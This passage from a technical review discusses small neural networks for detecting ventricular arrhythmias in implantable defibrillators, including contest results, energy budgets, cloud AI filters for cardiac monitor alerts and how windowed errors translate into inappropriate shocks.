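The convolution accounts for most of the computation because it uses the same few weights 37 times, although most of the parameters are in the first dense layer. The contest's processor ran at 80,000 clock cycles per millisecond, so it could do 12,000 multiplications quickly.

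At 32 bits each, the parameters take up about 11 kilobytes (kB). The window takes up another 5 kB of working memory. *VANet* (Chen, Gherardi and colleagues, 2023) estimates permanent storage from the size of all the weights, and working memory from the size of the largest intermediate result. The program's code also takes up space, often more than the weights do. In the paper's tests, a version with 466 parameters needed 31 kibibytes (KiB, 1,024 bytes each) of storage, while one with 776 parameters needed only 17 KiB.

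### Quantization and pruning

Networks usually train with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantization converts these to small whole numbers, which take up less memory and need simpler circuits to multiply. Tran, Tran and Do (2026), in *ECG-LDC*, use a common linear formula for their input signals, and it works for weights too:

q = round((x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min) × (2^b − 1)).

Here *b* is the number of bits. With 8 bits, *q* runs from 0 to 255. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, and one of them is 0.30. Then *q* is 1.30 / 2 × 255 = 165.75, which rounds to 166. Converted back, 166 stands for 0.302, so rounding has changed the weight by 0.002. The change can never be more than 0.004, half the distance between neighbouring values. (A memory fault can do much worse and turn a positive weight negative.)

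The range of values that the weights must cover matters as much as the number of bits used to store each one. A single very large weight stretches the range and makes every other weight less precise, so designers often set limits and move any weight outside them to the nearest limit. In *Toward Energy-Efficient and Low-Power Arrhythmia Detection for Wearable Devices*, Bulten, Rasheed and colleagues (2026) limited their weights to about ±0.992 and found that many ended up at one limit or the other.

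Designers can quantize a network after training, or simulate the rounding during training so that the other weights adapt to it. Bulten and colleagues could not train at 8 bits from the start, so they began at 16 bits and reduced the precision in stages. Training makes many small corrections to the weights, and any correction smaller than half a rounding step disappears when the weight is rounded again. The 8-bit network reached 93.7% accuracy on skin recordings, compared with 91.6% for the original 16-bit design. The lower precision evidently did little harm, but the gain doesn't show that 8 bits are better, because they had also changed other parts of the network.

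Pruning removes weights that contribute little, usually by setting them to zero. Qin, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A 10.60 μW 150 GOPS Mixed-Bit-Width Sparse CNN Accelerator*, pruned half the weights of an eight-layer network for ICD electrograms and built a chip that skips the zeros. An ordinary microcontroller multiplies by zero like any other number unless its program avoids it, so removing whole filters or layers is often more useful. The contest winners, for example, cut the network supplied by the organisers from five convolutional layers to one.

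A smaller network can be at least as accurate as a larger one. Chen and colleagues started with a network that had 154,518 parameters and was 93% accurate, and their final versions had between 466 and 1,040 parameters and were 95–97% accurate. However, they mixed electrograms with skin recordings and do not say whether the same person's recordings could appear in both the training and test data. If they could, all these accuracy figures may be too high.

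The last step is to convert the trained network into a form the device can run. Contest teams could use a tool called X-Cube-AI to turn it into C code for the microcontroller, although some wrote their own code to make the network run faster. The alternative is a dedicated circuit, which can use much less energy but is harder to change once implanted.

### The 2022 TinyML Design Contest

More than 150 teams from over 50 organisations entered the contest. Singular Medical, one of the Chinese companies developing ICDs, supplied more than 38,000 five-second segments from 90 people with single-chamber devices, which cardiologists had labelled with eight types of rhythm. VT, VF and ventricular flutter (a very fast, regular ventricular rhythm) counted as dangerous, and normal rhythm, premature ventricular beats, atrial fibrillation, atrial flutter and other SVTs as harmless.

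The organisers released the recordings of 76 people for training and kept those of the other 14 secret for the test. Splitting by patient matters because each person's beats have their own shape. If segments from the same person appear in both the training and test sets, a network can do well in the test by recognising the person, which does not help with a new patient.

The number of segments makes the dataset look larger than it is. The organisers cut each recording using a window that moved forward 0.6 seconds at a time, so neighbouring segments share 88% of their signal. All 38,000 segments may contain little more than six hours of distinct signal. The recordings came from a single company's devices and one electrode arrangement, so the results may not apply to other ICDs.

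Each program had to run on an 11-dollar board with an Arm Cortex-M4 processor, 256 KiB of flash memory for storage and 64 KiB of working memory. The organisers measured accuracy with the F-beta score, which combines sensitivity (also called recall) with PPV (also called precision):

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

They set β to 2, which gives more weight to recall. In terms of counts, the formula then becomes

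F_2 = 5 × TP / (5 × TP + 4 × FN + FP),

where TP is the number of dangerous segments that the program caught, FN the number it missed and FP the number of false alarms. One missed segment therefore costs as much as four false alarms. The invented detector from the first section, with 98 dangerous rhythms caught, 2 missed and 45 false alarms, would score 490 / 543, or 0.90.

Speed and size also earned points. If *L* is the average computing time in milliseconds and *M* the flash memory used in KiB, the final score was

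100 × F_2 + 20 × (1 − (L − 1) / 199) + 20 × (1 − (M − 5) / 251).

Of the top 40 teams, 36 used convolutional networks. The winners, from Georgia Tech, scored 135.43 out of 140, with an F-beta of 0.972. To make their small network less sensitive to details of the training recordings, they also trained it on copies turned upside down or mixed with random noise. The second team used three convolutional layers with 2, 4 and 8 filters. After each design change, they ran the network on the board and used the measured speed, memory and accuracy to decide what to change next.

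The third-placed program used a simple decision tree instead of a neural network. It counted the peaks in each segment that rose above about 2.1 times the signal's standard deviation, and classified the rhythm as dangerous if there were ten or more. If every beat produces one peak, that is a rate limit of 120 beats per minute, far below the 160 at which Boston Scientific's standard VT zone begins. The team chose both numbers with an automatic search, so the program was fitted to data, but it learned only a heart-rate limit. It used just 11.18 KiB of flash. The fifth-placed team also used a simple decision tree, and the two programs took 0.22 and 0.54 milliseconds per segment.

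Both programs had an F-beta above 0.93, but they classified only about 50% of SVT segments correctly. The fourth-placed team's network classified 92.31% correctly and the eighth-placed team's 91.72%. This is the contest's strongest evidence for neural networks, because SVT is the rhythm that heart rate alone cannot distinguish from VT. The overall score depended little on these hard cases, since a program could misclassify half the SVT segments and still come third.

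The scoring formula made this worse. Saving 10 milliseconds of computing time, or 12.5 KiB of memory, counted as much as raising F-beta by 0.01. The fourth-placed network had the highest F-beta, 0.978, but ranked below the peak counter because it was slower and larger. An ICD needs several seconds to detect an arrhythmia, so a few milliseconds would make no difference to a patient. Penalising memory use makes more sense, because an implant also needs memory to store recordings for doctors.

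Jia and colleagues suggest that the best designs could match or beat current industry standards. The contest could not show this, because no one ran an ICD's own rules on the same segments. The peak counters are a weak substitute because they lacked an ICD's discriminators. The SVT result also comes from at most 14 people. Atrial flutter, which can be fast and regular like VT, had fewer than 50 test segments, and the organisers left it out of the rhythm-by-rhythm results.

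### Later contests and papers

The 2023 contest set tighter limits, and its scoring took more account of differences between patients. TinyML Contest's *Contest Problems* (2023) names two boards, one with 8 kB of working memory and the other with 16 kB. On the 8 kB board, a five-second window of 32-bit numbers would fill more than half of the working memory before the network calculated anything. The organisers now calculated F-beta for each test patient and averaged the results, so a patient with many segments no longer counted for more than one with few. They also added a generalization score, the share of test patients for whom a program's F-beta was above 0.95.

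According to the TinyML Contest results, a team from TU Wien won with an average F-beta of 0.974, a computing time of 1.52 milliseconds and 12.83 KiB of flash. Its generalization score, the share of test patients for whom F-beta reached 0.95, was 0.895. All the generalization scores in the results table are multiples of 1/19, so there were evidently 19 test patients, and the winning network fell short of 0.95 in two of them. The team with the highest average F-beta, 0.978, also fell short in two. The tenth-placed program averaged 0.936 but fell short in six. A high average can hide poor detection in an individual patient, who would have the device for years.

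Hwang, So and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Ventricular Arrhythmias Detection on Microcontrollers with Optimized 1D CNN*, report an F-beta of 0.993 with a network that takes up 24.3 KiB and runs in 2.6 milliseconds. They trained it with a gradient reversal layer, a technique typically used to discourage a network from relying on features that reveal where a recording came from. Their generalization score of 0.9375 equals 15 out of 16, which isn't possible with the 19 patients in the 2023 contest's test group, so they must have used a different group. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement over the contest results comes from the network.

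The memory problem is largely solved for boards like these, but real implants may have weaker processors. *Premature ventricular contraction detection and estimation of daily burden* describes a way for an implanted monitor to detect extra beats from the ventricles. The detector uses logistic regression, one of the simplest learned models, which takes a weighted sum of a few measurements and converts it into a probability. On a standard set of recordings from skin electrodes, it found 87.9% of the extra beats, and 96.4% of its detections were correct. Many of the published methods it was compared with need more computation than the monitor's processor can handle.

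### How long the patient waits

When computing takes only a few milliseconds, nearly all the delay comes from collecting the signal. A five-second window is filled with VF only after the VF has lasted five seconds. Before that, the window includes some of the earlier rhythm, and the network may or may not recognise the change. Shorter windows allow a faster response but contain fewer beats. At 180 beats per minute, a two-second window holds about six.

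Designers also avoid acting on a single window. *Personalized Deep Learning for Ventricular Arrhythmias Detection on Medical IoT Systems* (2020) presents an early network for implants, which takes up 26.5 kB of storage and at most 4.54 kB for intermediate results. The network classifies two seconds of signal at a time, and the rhythm is classified as shockable only after four dangerous windows in a row. The designers chose this eight-second total because conventional detection takes about five to nine seconds. A single dangerous window misclassified as safe restarts the count, much as one long interval resets Medtronic's VT counter.

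Qin and colleagues instead classify six windows and take a vote, so the result can still be right if one window is misclassified. Each window lasts 2.05 seconds, so the vote needs about 12 seconds of signal if the windows do not overlap. Voting raised accuracy from 92.35% for single windows to 99.95%, although a gain of this size depends on the errors in successive windows being largely independent. The chip needs only 35 microseconds to process a window, so making it ten times faster would not deliver the shock noticeably sooner for the patient.

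A delay of 8 to 12 seconds is similar to the detection times in current ICD settings, so it is not necessarily a disadvantage. It would become one if the device started collecting the network's first window only when its ordinary counter was full, because the two delays would then add up. A small buffer that always holds the last few seconds of electrogram would avoid this.

### An energy budget

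The contest board uses about 30 milliwatts (mW) while it is computing. If the network takes 1 millisecond, each classification uses 30 microjoules (µJ). Suppose the device classifies a new window every 0.6 seconds, the same step that the organisers used to cut up the recordings. The average power is then

30 mW × 1 ms / 600 ms = 0.05 mW, or 50 microwatts (µW).

Jia and colleagues write that an ICD should last five to eight years and that its detection method should draw between 10 and 100 microamperes (µA), but they give no source for the current range. Drawing 50 µW from a battery of about 3 volts takes 17 µA, which is near the low end of that range. The top of the range seems too generous, because 100 µA over eight years adds up to 7 ampere-hours, more than most phone batteries hold. A network that runs continuously at 50 µW would still be a considerable burden. It would use almost 1,600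 joules a year, as much as 44 shocks of 36 joules, not counting the energy lost in charging the capacitors.

This calculation also leaves out the board's idle power of 1.5 mW, which is 30 times the network's average power. At 3 volts that is 500 µA, five times the top of the range. Some of this may come from parts that an implant would not need, such as the circuit for loading and debugging programs. Even so, an ICD could not use this board's electronics unchanged, however small the network. The contest did not measure energy separately, because the organisers reasoned that a faster program on the same board uses less of it. That works for comparing programs, but a program's speed does not show how much power the board uses when idle.

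An implant can save most of the battery energy the network would use by running it only when it is likely to matter. An ICD already counts heartbeats continuously, and the counter can start the network when the rate passes a limit. The table shows the effect for the same network. The hours per day are invented, since the real hours depend on the patient and the limit.

| When the network runs | Average power | Current at 3 volts | Energy per year |
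|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every 0.6 seconds, all day | 50 µW | 17 µA | 1,580 J |
| Every 0.6 seconds, 2 hours a day | 4.2 µW | 1.4 µA | 130 J |
| Every 0.6 seconds, 15 minutes a day | 0.5 µW | 0.2 µA | 16 J |
| Every 10 seconds, all day | 3 µW | 1 µA | 95 J |

If the heart rate is fast for 15 minutes a day, a year of classification uses less than half the energy of one shock. A lower wake-up limit catches slower VT but also activates the network during exercise, so the second row uses eight times as much energy as the third.

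The network now depends on the beat counter. If undersensing keeps the measured rate below the limit during VF, the network never runs. The network could therefore help prevent inappropriate shocks but not this kind of missed arrhythmia. A designer could add other triggers, such as the low waves and long gaps that Abbott's VF Therapy Assurance uses. Alternatively, the network could run every ten seconds regardless of the measured rate. This would draw only about 1 µA (last row) and would not require the counter to be right.

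### Chips that use less power

Qin and colleagues' chip is one of the few low-power designs that have been both manufactured and run on ICD electrograms. It uses 10.6 µW on average, or 3.5 µA at 3 volts. This average presumably includes idle time between windows, since the chip could hardly perform its 150 billion operations per second on 10.6 µW while working. The chip is larger than this network needs, with only 128 of its 512 processing units in use. The accuracy figures are the main weakness, because Qin and colleagues do not say whether the training and test recordings came from different patients.

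Most of the newer designs have only been tested on recordings made from the skin, usually from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database. It contains 48 half-hour ECGs from 47 people, and the usual task is to sort single heartbeats into classes such as normal, early beats from above the ventricles and early beats from the ventricles. None of these classes is VF. A good result on this task shows that a circuit can analyse heart signals using few computing resources, but not that it can decide when to shock.

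One approach is to use spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses and do most of their work when a pulse arrives, so they should use little power when the signal is quiet. In practice, their power use varies widely. *The Promise of Spiking Neural Networks for Ubiquitous Computing* (2025), a survey, includes a heartbeat classifier that needs 0.031 µJ per classification, but also a system that draws 722 µW, far too much for an implant to run continuously. Another design uses two networks. The first detects an abnormal beat and activates the second, which identifies it. With both running, the design draws an estimated 77 mW, more than twice as much as the contest board.

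Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers*, avoid multiplication in the classifier altogether. In a logic-gate network, each unit is one of the 16 possible gates with two binary inputs. During training, each unit is a weighted mixture of all 16, and afterwards the designers keep only the gate with the largest weight. Units in a lookup-table network can have more inputs. A unit with six inputs has a table of 64 entries, one for each combination of zeros and ones, and training fills in the table. Engineers could later load new entries without changing the circuit.

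The classifier needs 0.46 nanojoules per beat, but preparing its inputs takes 8.25 microjoules, about 18,000 times as much. These figures exclude the energy needed to find the beats, because the researchers took the beat positions from the database. An ICD already detects beats, so it could share some of that work with the classifier.

Mommen and colleagues also found that their logic-gate networks were less accurate on patients not used in training. Accuracy reached 98.35% when beats from the same people appeared in both training and testing, but 94.41% at best when the patients were separate. Labeling every beat normal would have scored 89.81% in the second test. The network that best detected early beats from above the ventricles found only 34% of them.

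Tran and colleagues use low-dimensional computing, which represents each measurement as a short string of ones and zeros. The circuit combines these strings into one long string for the whole beat, compares it with a stored string for each class, and picks the class with the most matching bits. The method needs 3.86 kB of memory and reached 97.18% accuracy, but the researchers split the beats at random, so the training and test sets included beats from the same people. Their prototype also used 1.71 watts because they built it on a general-purpose programmable chip. A dedicated chip should need far less, but they have not yet made one.

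Not all recent work aims for the smallest possible model. *ArrythML* (Nagarajan and Polachan, 2026) trained a network to reproduce normal heartbeats, so that a large reproduction error would reveal an abnormal one. The network takes up about 180 kB and runs in 9 milliseconds on a microcontroller. It found 84% of abnormal segments after the researchers removed ambiguous cases from the test.

| Design | Test signal | Separate patients? | Accuracy | Power or energy |
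|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Qin and colleagues | ICD electrograms | Not stated | 92.35% per window | 10.6 µW |
| Mommen and colleagues | Skin ECG | Yes | About 94% | 8.25 µJ per beat |
| Tran and colleagues | Skin ECG | No | 97.18% | 1.71 W (prototype) |
| Bulten and colleagues | Skin ECG | Not stated | 93.7% | 3.07 µW |

The power figures are hard to compare because a slow circuit can draw little power but use more energy per classification. At a clock speed of 12 kilohertz, Bulten and colleagues' design draws 3.07 µW but takes about 0.7 seconds per classification, so each one uses 2.17 µJ. At 100 megahertz it draws 3,000 times as much power but finishes in less than a tenth of a millisecond, using only 0.8 µJ. The faster clock therefore drains the battery less, provided the circuit can switch off completely afterwards.

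Circuits often use power even when idle, because a small current leaks through them. One spiking chip that Mommen and colleagues cite needs 0.3 µJ per classification and leaks 1.14 µW. The leak alone uses about twice as much energy as the ordinary contest network's calculations would if it ran for 15 minutes a day. For a network that wakes only at high heart rates, low idle power therefore matters more than an unusual way of computing. The new designs would help more if the network ran all the time, which may be necessary to catch VF that the beat counter misses.

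## Implanted monitors that pass recordings to a model in the cloud

An implanted monitor can avoid most of these limits on power and memory because it doesn't deliver treatment. It can use a simple rule to record suspicious rhythms and send the recordings to a server, where a much larger network identifies which ones show a real arrhythmia. Thousands of patients already have monitors that work this way, and their results show how learned rhythm classifiers perform in everyday use.

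### From the implant to the clinic

The implant first applies a rule based mainly on the timing of beats. The rule detects atrial fibrillation from irregular intervals over a period such as two minutes, and a pause, in which the heart seems to stop for several seconds, from a single long interval. It has to be sensitive because later stages can remove false alerts but cannot add missing ones. When the rule is met, the implant stores a stretch of electrogram. Birgersdotter-Green, Ojeda and colleagues (2025), in *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor*, set Abbott's Assert-IQ monitors to keep the 30 seconds before detection and the 60 seconds after it.

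The implant then sends the recording to a phone app or a bedside unit, which forwards it to the manufacturer's server. A convolutional network there classifies the recording as a true or false detection. The server hides recordings classified as false, and a clinician reviews the rest.

The network can correct the implant's errors because it analyses the whole waveform. If the implant misses two small beats and reports a pause, the beats are still in the recording, and a network trained on similar cases may recognise them.

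### Medtronic, Abbott and Implicity

Medtronic applies its AccuRhythm AI networks only to alerts for atrial fibrillation and pauses. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data came from more than a million ECGs labelled by experts. The server hides an alert only if the network classifies it as false, so uncertain cases still reach the clinic. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of alerts that bypass the networks, including events that coincide with symptoms, atrial fibrillation that lasts more than an hour, and pauses in patients who seldom have them.

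FDA cleared two Abbott networks in September 2025, CARE-AF for atrial fibrillation and CARE-Pause for pauses. Innolitics' *Assert-IQ (DM5000); Assert-IQ (DM5300); Assert-IQ (DM5500); Merlin.net (MN7000)* (2025) reproduces the clearance summary. Abbott added the networks to its server and did not change the implant's hardware or software. In Abbott's *Changing the Game* (2026), a company engineer explains that the networks do not drain the implant's battery and that Abbott locked their parameters when it applied to FDA.

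The atrial fibrillation network that Birgersdotter-Green and colleagues describe has a series of convolutional layers, with more filters in the deeper ones, and pooling layers in between that shorten the signal. A final pooling step averages each filter's output over the whole recording. Dense layers then turn these averages into an estimated probability that the episode is real.

Abbott trained this network with a focal loss, which makes it concentrate on difficult recordings. If *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the basic form of the loss is

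L = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p.

With γ = 0, this is the ordinary loss for a classifier, and a recording with *p* = 0.5 counts about 7 times as much as one with *p* = 0.9. With γ = 2, a common choice, it counts about 160 times as much. Easy recordings then have almost no influence on the weights, even if there are many.

Implicity trained the first version of its filter on recordings from Medtronic devices (Implicity, *ILR ECG Analyzer*, 2022). The new version can analyse recordings from Medtronic, Abbott, Biotronik and Boston Scientific devices, and FDA cleared it in July 2026, according to Hodson (*Implicity ILR ECG Analyzer Receives FDA Clearance*, 2026). It can serve as a second filter for alerts that a manufacturer's own network has let through. Varma, Wadhwa and colleagues, at least one of whom works for Implicity, tested it on 2,659 episodes from 1,710 patients (*Performance of a cloud-based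 AI solution for reducing false positive alerts*, 2026).

| Filter | Alerts tested | Patients | False alerts removed | True alerts kept |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AccuRhythm AI (LINQ II) | Atrial fibrillation | 955 | 88.2% | 99.2% |
| AccuRhythm AI (LINQ II) | Pause | 382 | 97.4% | 100% |
| CARE-AF | Atrial fibrillation | 911 | 81.0% | 97.3% |
| CARE-Pause | Pause | 1,498 | 90.6% | 99.2% |
| Implicity, after a manufacturer's AI | Several rhythms | 1,710 in both groups | 61.6% | 98.3% |
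| Implicity, no manufacturer's AI | Several rhythms | | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The last column shows relative sensitivity, which is the share of the implant's true detections that the filter kept. Arrhythmias that the implant missed do not lower this figure.

Implicity's filter removed a smaller share of false alerts from monitors whose manufacturers already use AI, probably because the manufacturer's AI had already removed the ones that were easiest to recognize. A second filter also loses more true alerts. If the first keeps 97.3% of them and the second keeps 98.3% of those, the clinic receives 95.6%. The figures for Implicity also leave out 22% of the episodes, mostly or entirely because the experts could not interpret them confidently, but a clinic would still have to deal with such recordings.

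A filter is less useful when few of the alerts it receives are true, because its PPV falls. With CARE-AF's figures, a filter would reach a PPV of 95% if 80% of the monitor's alerts were true, but 63% if only 25% were true. In the second case, more than a third of the alerts the clinician sees would still be false.

Birgersdotter-Green and colleagues tested CARE-AF against a Holter monitor, a portable ECG recorder, which 135 people wore for up to a week. The implants reported 1,256 episodes of atrial fibrillation, of which 1,004 were true. The network kept all the true episodes and removed 183 of the 252 false ones, raising PPV from 79.9% to 93.6%. The reduction in false alerts was smaller when counted by patient. Of the 96 people with no atrial fibrillation on the Holter, 16 had at least one false alert before filtering and 11 did afterwards. Everyone in the study had a history of atrial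 fibrillation, so PPV would probably be lower in most other patients. Five authors were Abbott employees.

### Boston Scientific's check runs in the implant

Both stages of Boston Scientific's "dual-stage algorithm" run inside the implant. According to *LUX-Dx™ Insertable Cardiac Monitor System*, the manual for the first LUX-Dx monitor, the device stores an episode of atrial fibrillation only after detecting and verifying it, then uploads it the next time the device connects. In the newer LUX-Dx II and II+, the implant also evaluates the signal, while the phone and server transmit and display the results, according to Innolitics' *FDA 510(k) Clearance Letter* (2025).

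One of these checks uses machine learning. The monitor first looks for a fast rhythm much as an ICD does, by checking whether eight of ten beats are above a rate limit. In the II+, a machine-learned decision tree then classifies the episode as VT or SVT, or rejects it as noise, according to Boston Scientific's *LUX-Dx II+™ ICM System Algorithm Overview* (2023). Telling VT from SVT is also the main job of an ICD's discriminators. The overview states that the system verifies data before sending results, so the tree almost certainly runs in the implant. The overview gives no accuracy figures for the tree, and the FDA clearance letter does not mention machine learning.

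Checking episodes in the implant saves transmissions, but the device may permanently discard a real arrhythmia. The manual warns that the device's filters can leave true episodes unrecorded, including fine VF, in which the waves are very small. When a server rejects an episode, the implant has already sent the recording, so the manufacturer can still count or re-examine it.

### An independent comparison of four manufacturers

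*Accuracy of implantable loop recorders* (Kamsani, Middeldorp and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of these monitors. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,140 patients, about 283 for each manufacturer, from a database of 437,351 episodes recorded in 6,756 patients at 25 centres between January 2022 and March 2023. Two physicians judged each of these patients' 25,826 alerts without access to clinical information, and a third helped to settle disagreements. The researchers registered the study only after they had finished collecting the data. The registration, ANZCTR's *Comparison of accuracy between different implantable loop recorders* (2024), lists the University of Adelaide as the funder.

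| Monitor | Overall PPV | Fast rhythm | Slow rhythm | Pause |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Boston Scientific LUX-Dx | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Medtronic LINQ II with AccuRhythm AI | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.36 | Between 0.01 and 0.70 |
| Abbott Confirm Rx | 0.51 | 0.27 | Between 0.36 and 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Biotronik Biomonitor III | 0.23 | 0.62 | Between 0.36 and 0.96 | Between 0.01 and 0.70 |

Extra beats caused 75.8% of Biotronik's false alerts for atrial fibrillation and other fast atrial rhythms, because they make the rhythm irregular and a timing rule detects irregularity. Another 5.3% came from extra beats combined with noise or oversensing, 5.2% from oversensing alone, 3.9% from natural variation in the normal rhythm, and 3.6% from noise alone. Undersensing was the main cause of Medtronic's false alerts for slow rhythms. Only about 1% of Abbott's pause alerts were real, and undersensing caused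 79.8% of the false ones.

These results do not show that cloud networks work badly. AccuRhythm does not check alerts for fast or slow rhythms, so Medtronic's low PPVs in those columns reflect the implant's own rules. The Abbott monitor was an older model, tested years before CARE-AF and CARE-Pause were available. Boston Scientific's lead suggests that a good check inside the implant can do as well as a network on a server. But the study measured only PPV, and a stricter check can raise PPV while discarding more real arrhythmias. The mix of alerts also differed, with fast atrial rhythms making up 68.0% of Medtronic's alerts and only 35.7% of Boston Scientific's.

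The results are also a poor guide to ICDs, since only 2.1% of the patients had a monitor because of VT.

### Later results from clinics

Katapadi and colleagues reached almost the opposite ranking with data collected from 19,320 American patients between July 2022 and April 2024. They counted non-actionable alerts, which include false alerts and true ones that repeat what the clinic already knows. Medtronic's LINQ II with AccuRhythm produced 3.5 of these per patient per year, compared with 13.2 for Boston Scientific's monitors and between 7.1 and 7.5 for the other groups. A monitor can have a high PPV and still send many alerts, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict. But Katapadi and colleagues did not adjust for differences between patients. Medtronic paid the journal's open-access fee and employed two of the authors, and two others owned shares in the company that supplied the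 data.

AccuRhythm has removed fewer false alerts in some clinics than in Medtronic's own tests. *Optimising implantable loop recorder alerts with artificial intelligence* (Arabia, Calvi and colleagues, 2025) studied 800 patients and found that AccuRhythm removed 62% of false pause alerts and 33% of false atrial fibrillation alerts. All the remaining false alerts came from patients whose beats measured less than 0.4 mV at the implant. A better network or a better implant position might help these patients.

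Alexander and colleagues studied 445 patients in Scotland, nearly all of whom had a monitor because of fainting. After Medtronic switched on the filter in May 2025, the number of alerts that staff reviewed fell by 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509. The filter removed 1,007 alerts, or 29% of those that would otherwise have reached the clinics, so the total would have fallen by 745 even without it. The researchers report 12 months of data from after the switch-on, but their paper appeared less than 11 months later, in April 2026. A shorter period of data collection may therefore explain part of the fall of 745.

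Seven percent of the Scottish patients produced more than 90% of the alerts, so a few people with small beats or frequent extra beats can determine how much work a filter saves. Abbott's FDA test used at most two episodes per patient. This limit stops a few people from dominating the accuracy figures, but it makes the figures less useful for predicting a clinic's workload.

False alerts remain common even with the newer monitors. Cardiac Rhythm News' *Analyses reveal why false positives persist in AI-equipped implantable cardiac monitors* (2026) reports on Implicity's analysis of the episodes that Varma and colleagues used. Among episodes from monitors with a manufacturer's AI, experts judged 32.9% non-actionable and could not classify another 30.6%. Implicity has an interest in this finding because it sells a second filter.

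None of these clinic studies followed patients to see whether hiding an alert had harmed anyone. Biotronik's SmartECG avoids that risk by labelling suspected false alerts without hiding them, but this leaves staff with more alerts to review.

### What a server cannot do

A network on a server cannot detect an arrhythmia that the implant never stored. In the Holter study, Abbott's implants missed about 3 of 522 episodes of atrial fibrillation, which CARE-AF therefore could not analyse. Such misses rarely matter much in atrial fibrillation, because patients usually have more episodes, but a first episode of VF may be fatal. If undersensing keeps the measured rate below the implant's limit during VF, the server receives no recording to analyse.

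Transmission is also far too slow for a decision about a shock. *Preliminary results from the LUX‐Dx insertable cardiac monitor remote programming and performance* (Stolen, Rosman and colleagues, 2022) reported that daily uploads from Boston Scientific's monitors succeeded 86% of the time. The paper also cites Chokesuwattanaskul and colleagues (2019), who studied Medtronic's Reveal LINQ. Of the life-threatening events identified in that study, only 11.7% reached the server within 24 hours, and 35.8% took more than ten days. Boston Scientific, a competitor of Medtronic, employed four of the 2022 paper's eight authors, but its own system was also slow to deliver new settings, which took a median of almost 16 hours to reach the implant through the patient's app.

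An ICD has only seconds to decide whether to shock, whereas Abbott's monitors in the Holter study kept recording for a minute after detection. These systems send most data on a schedule, so engineers could build a faster connection, but a phone can still be switched off, out of battery or in another room when VF begins. An ICD that relied on a server would need a complete detector of its own for those times, so a learned model that helps decide whether to shock has to run inside the implant.

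A server could still help people with ICDs by reviewing recordings afterwards. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* describes a network that classifies fast atrial episodes recorded by pacemakers and defibrillators. In a test at an outside hospital, clinicians who accepted the network's output whenever its confidence exceeded 95% would have had 92% fewer episodes to review, without missing any atrial arrhythmias. A clinic that finds atrial fibrillation sooner may be able to treat it or change the ICD's settings before it causes an inappropriate shock.

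## How errors on short recordings turn into inappropriate shocks and missed arrhythmias

Researchers usually test learned detectors on windows of a few seconds. But a patient has an ICD for years and needs to know how often it will shock by mistake and whether it will treat a real episode of VF. Accuracy on short windows doesn't predict either well, mainly because a network's errors tend to come in long runs with a common cause.

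### From one window to a year of use

A year contains about 6.3 million five-second windows. A network that classifies 99.9% of harmless windows correctly would still misclassify about 6,300 windows per patient per year, or 17 a day, which is far too many for an ICD to deliver a shock after each one.

Designers therefore add a persistence rule, which makes the device wait for several dangerous windows before it treats. If the device needs three in a row and the errors are independent, the expected number of false detections per patient per year is

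6.3 million × 0.001³ ≈ 0.006,

or one in about 160 years. Current devices do worse than that. The rates of inappropriate treatment in *Head-to-Head Comparison of Single- Versus Dual-Chamber ICD Discriminators for Tachyarrhythmia Detection* work out at roughly 1.3 to 1.8 patients in 100 per year. On this calculation, a network with 99.9% specificity would be two to three times better than a modern ICD. The calculation is wrong, though, because the errors are not independent.

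### Why errors come in runs

An SVT that lasts ten minutes fills 120 windows. The beats keep much the same shape and rate throughout, so if the network misclassifies one window as VT, it will probably misclassify the next one for the same reason. Three consecutive windows classified as VT are therefore hardly better evidence than one.

Overall specificity can be high even when a network's errors cluster in SVT episodes. A patient who spends nine hours a year in SVT is in SVT for 0.1% of the time. A network that classified every one of those SVT windows as VT, and every other window correctly, would have a specificity of 99.9%. Its 6,300 errors would fall into about 53 ten-minute episodes, and it would wrongly detect VT in all of them. The same number of errors scattered at random would almost never satisfy the detection rule.

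Running the network only when the heart is beating fast doesn't solve the problem. If that happened for 15 minutes a day, the network would classify about 66,000 windows a year instead of 6.3 million, but these would include nearly all the SVT, so the relevant figure is its specificity for SVT. In the TinyML contest, the best networks for which Jia and colleagues give figures misclassified about 8% of SVT windows.

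The table shows the chance that a network with this error rate wrongly detects VT at some point in a ten-minute SVT. In one column, each window has an independent 8% chance of error. In the other, the network misclassifies every window in 8% of SVT episodes and none in the rest.

| Dangerous windows needed in a row | Shortest delay | Independent errors | Whole episodes misclassified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
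| 1 | 5 s | Almost 100% | 8% |
| 3 | 15 s | 5% | 8% |
| 6 | 30 s | 0.003% | 8% |

If the network's errors are independent from one recording to the next, a longer detection rule removes nearly all false detections. If the network misclassifies whole episodes of SVT, a longer rule only delays the inappropriate shock, unless the SVT stops first. Real networks fall between these extremes.

*Learning to Learn Personalized Neural Network for Ventricular Arrhythmias Detection*, by Jia, Wang and colleagues, shows how far from independent a network's errors can be. The test used ICD-type electrograms from 78 people, cut into two-second windows, and the detector needed four windows in a row classified as dangerous. Before any adjustment to individual patients, the network misclassified 5.6% of about 5,100 harmless windows. If those errors had been independent, the whole test would have produced at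 most 0.05 false detections. It produced about ten, in 4.6% of the 214 harmless events, so requiring four windows in a row removed hardly any of the errors.

A better estimate therefore starts with episodes:

inappropriate shocks per patient-year = *n* × *m* × *s*.

Here *n* is the number of harmless episodes per year that are fast and long enough to reach the detector, and *m* is the chance that the network misclassifies an episode for long enough to satisfy the rule. The last term, *s*, is the average number of shocks per false detection. It can be below one because the device may try pacing first or cancel the shock, or above one because an SVT that continues after a shock can trigger another. With invented values of two episodes a year, a 5% chance of misclassification and 0.5 shocks per false detection, the result is 0.05 shocks per patient per year, or five a year among 100 patients.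 Other causes of false detection, such as electrical noise, need their own terms.

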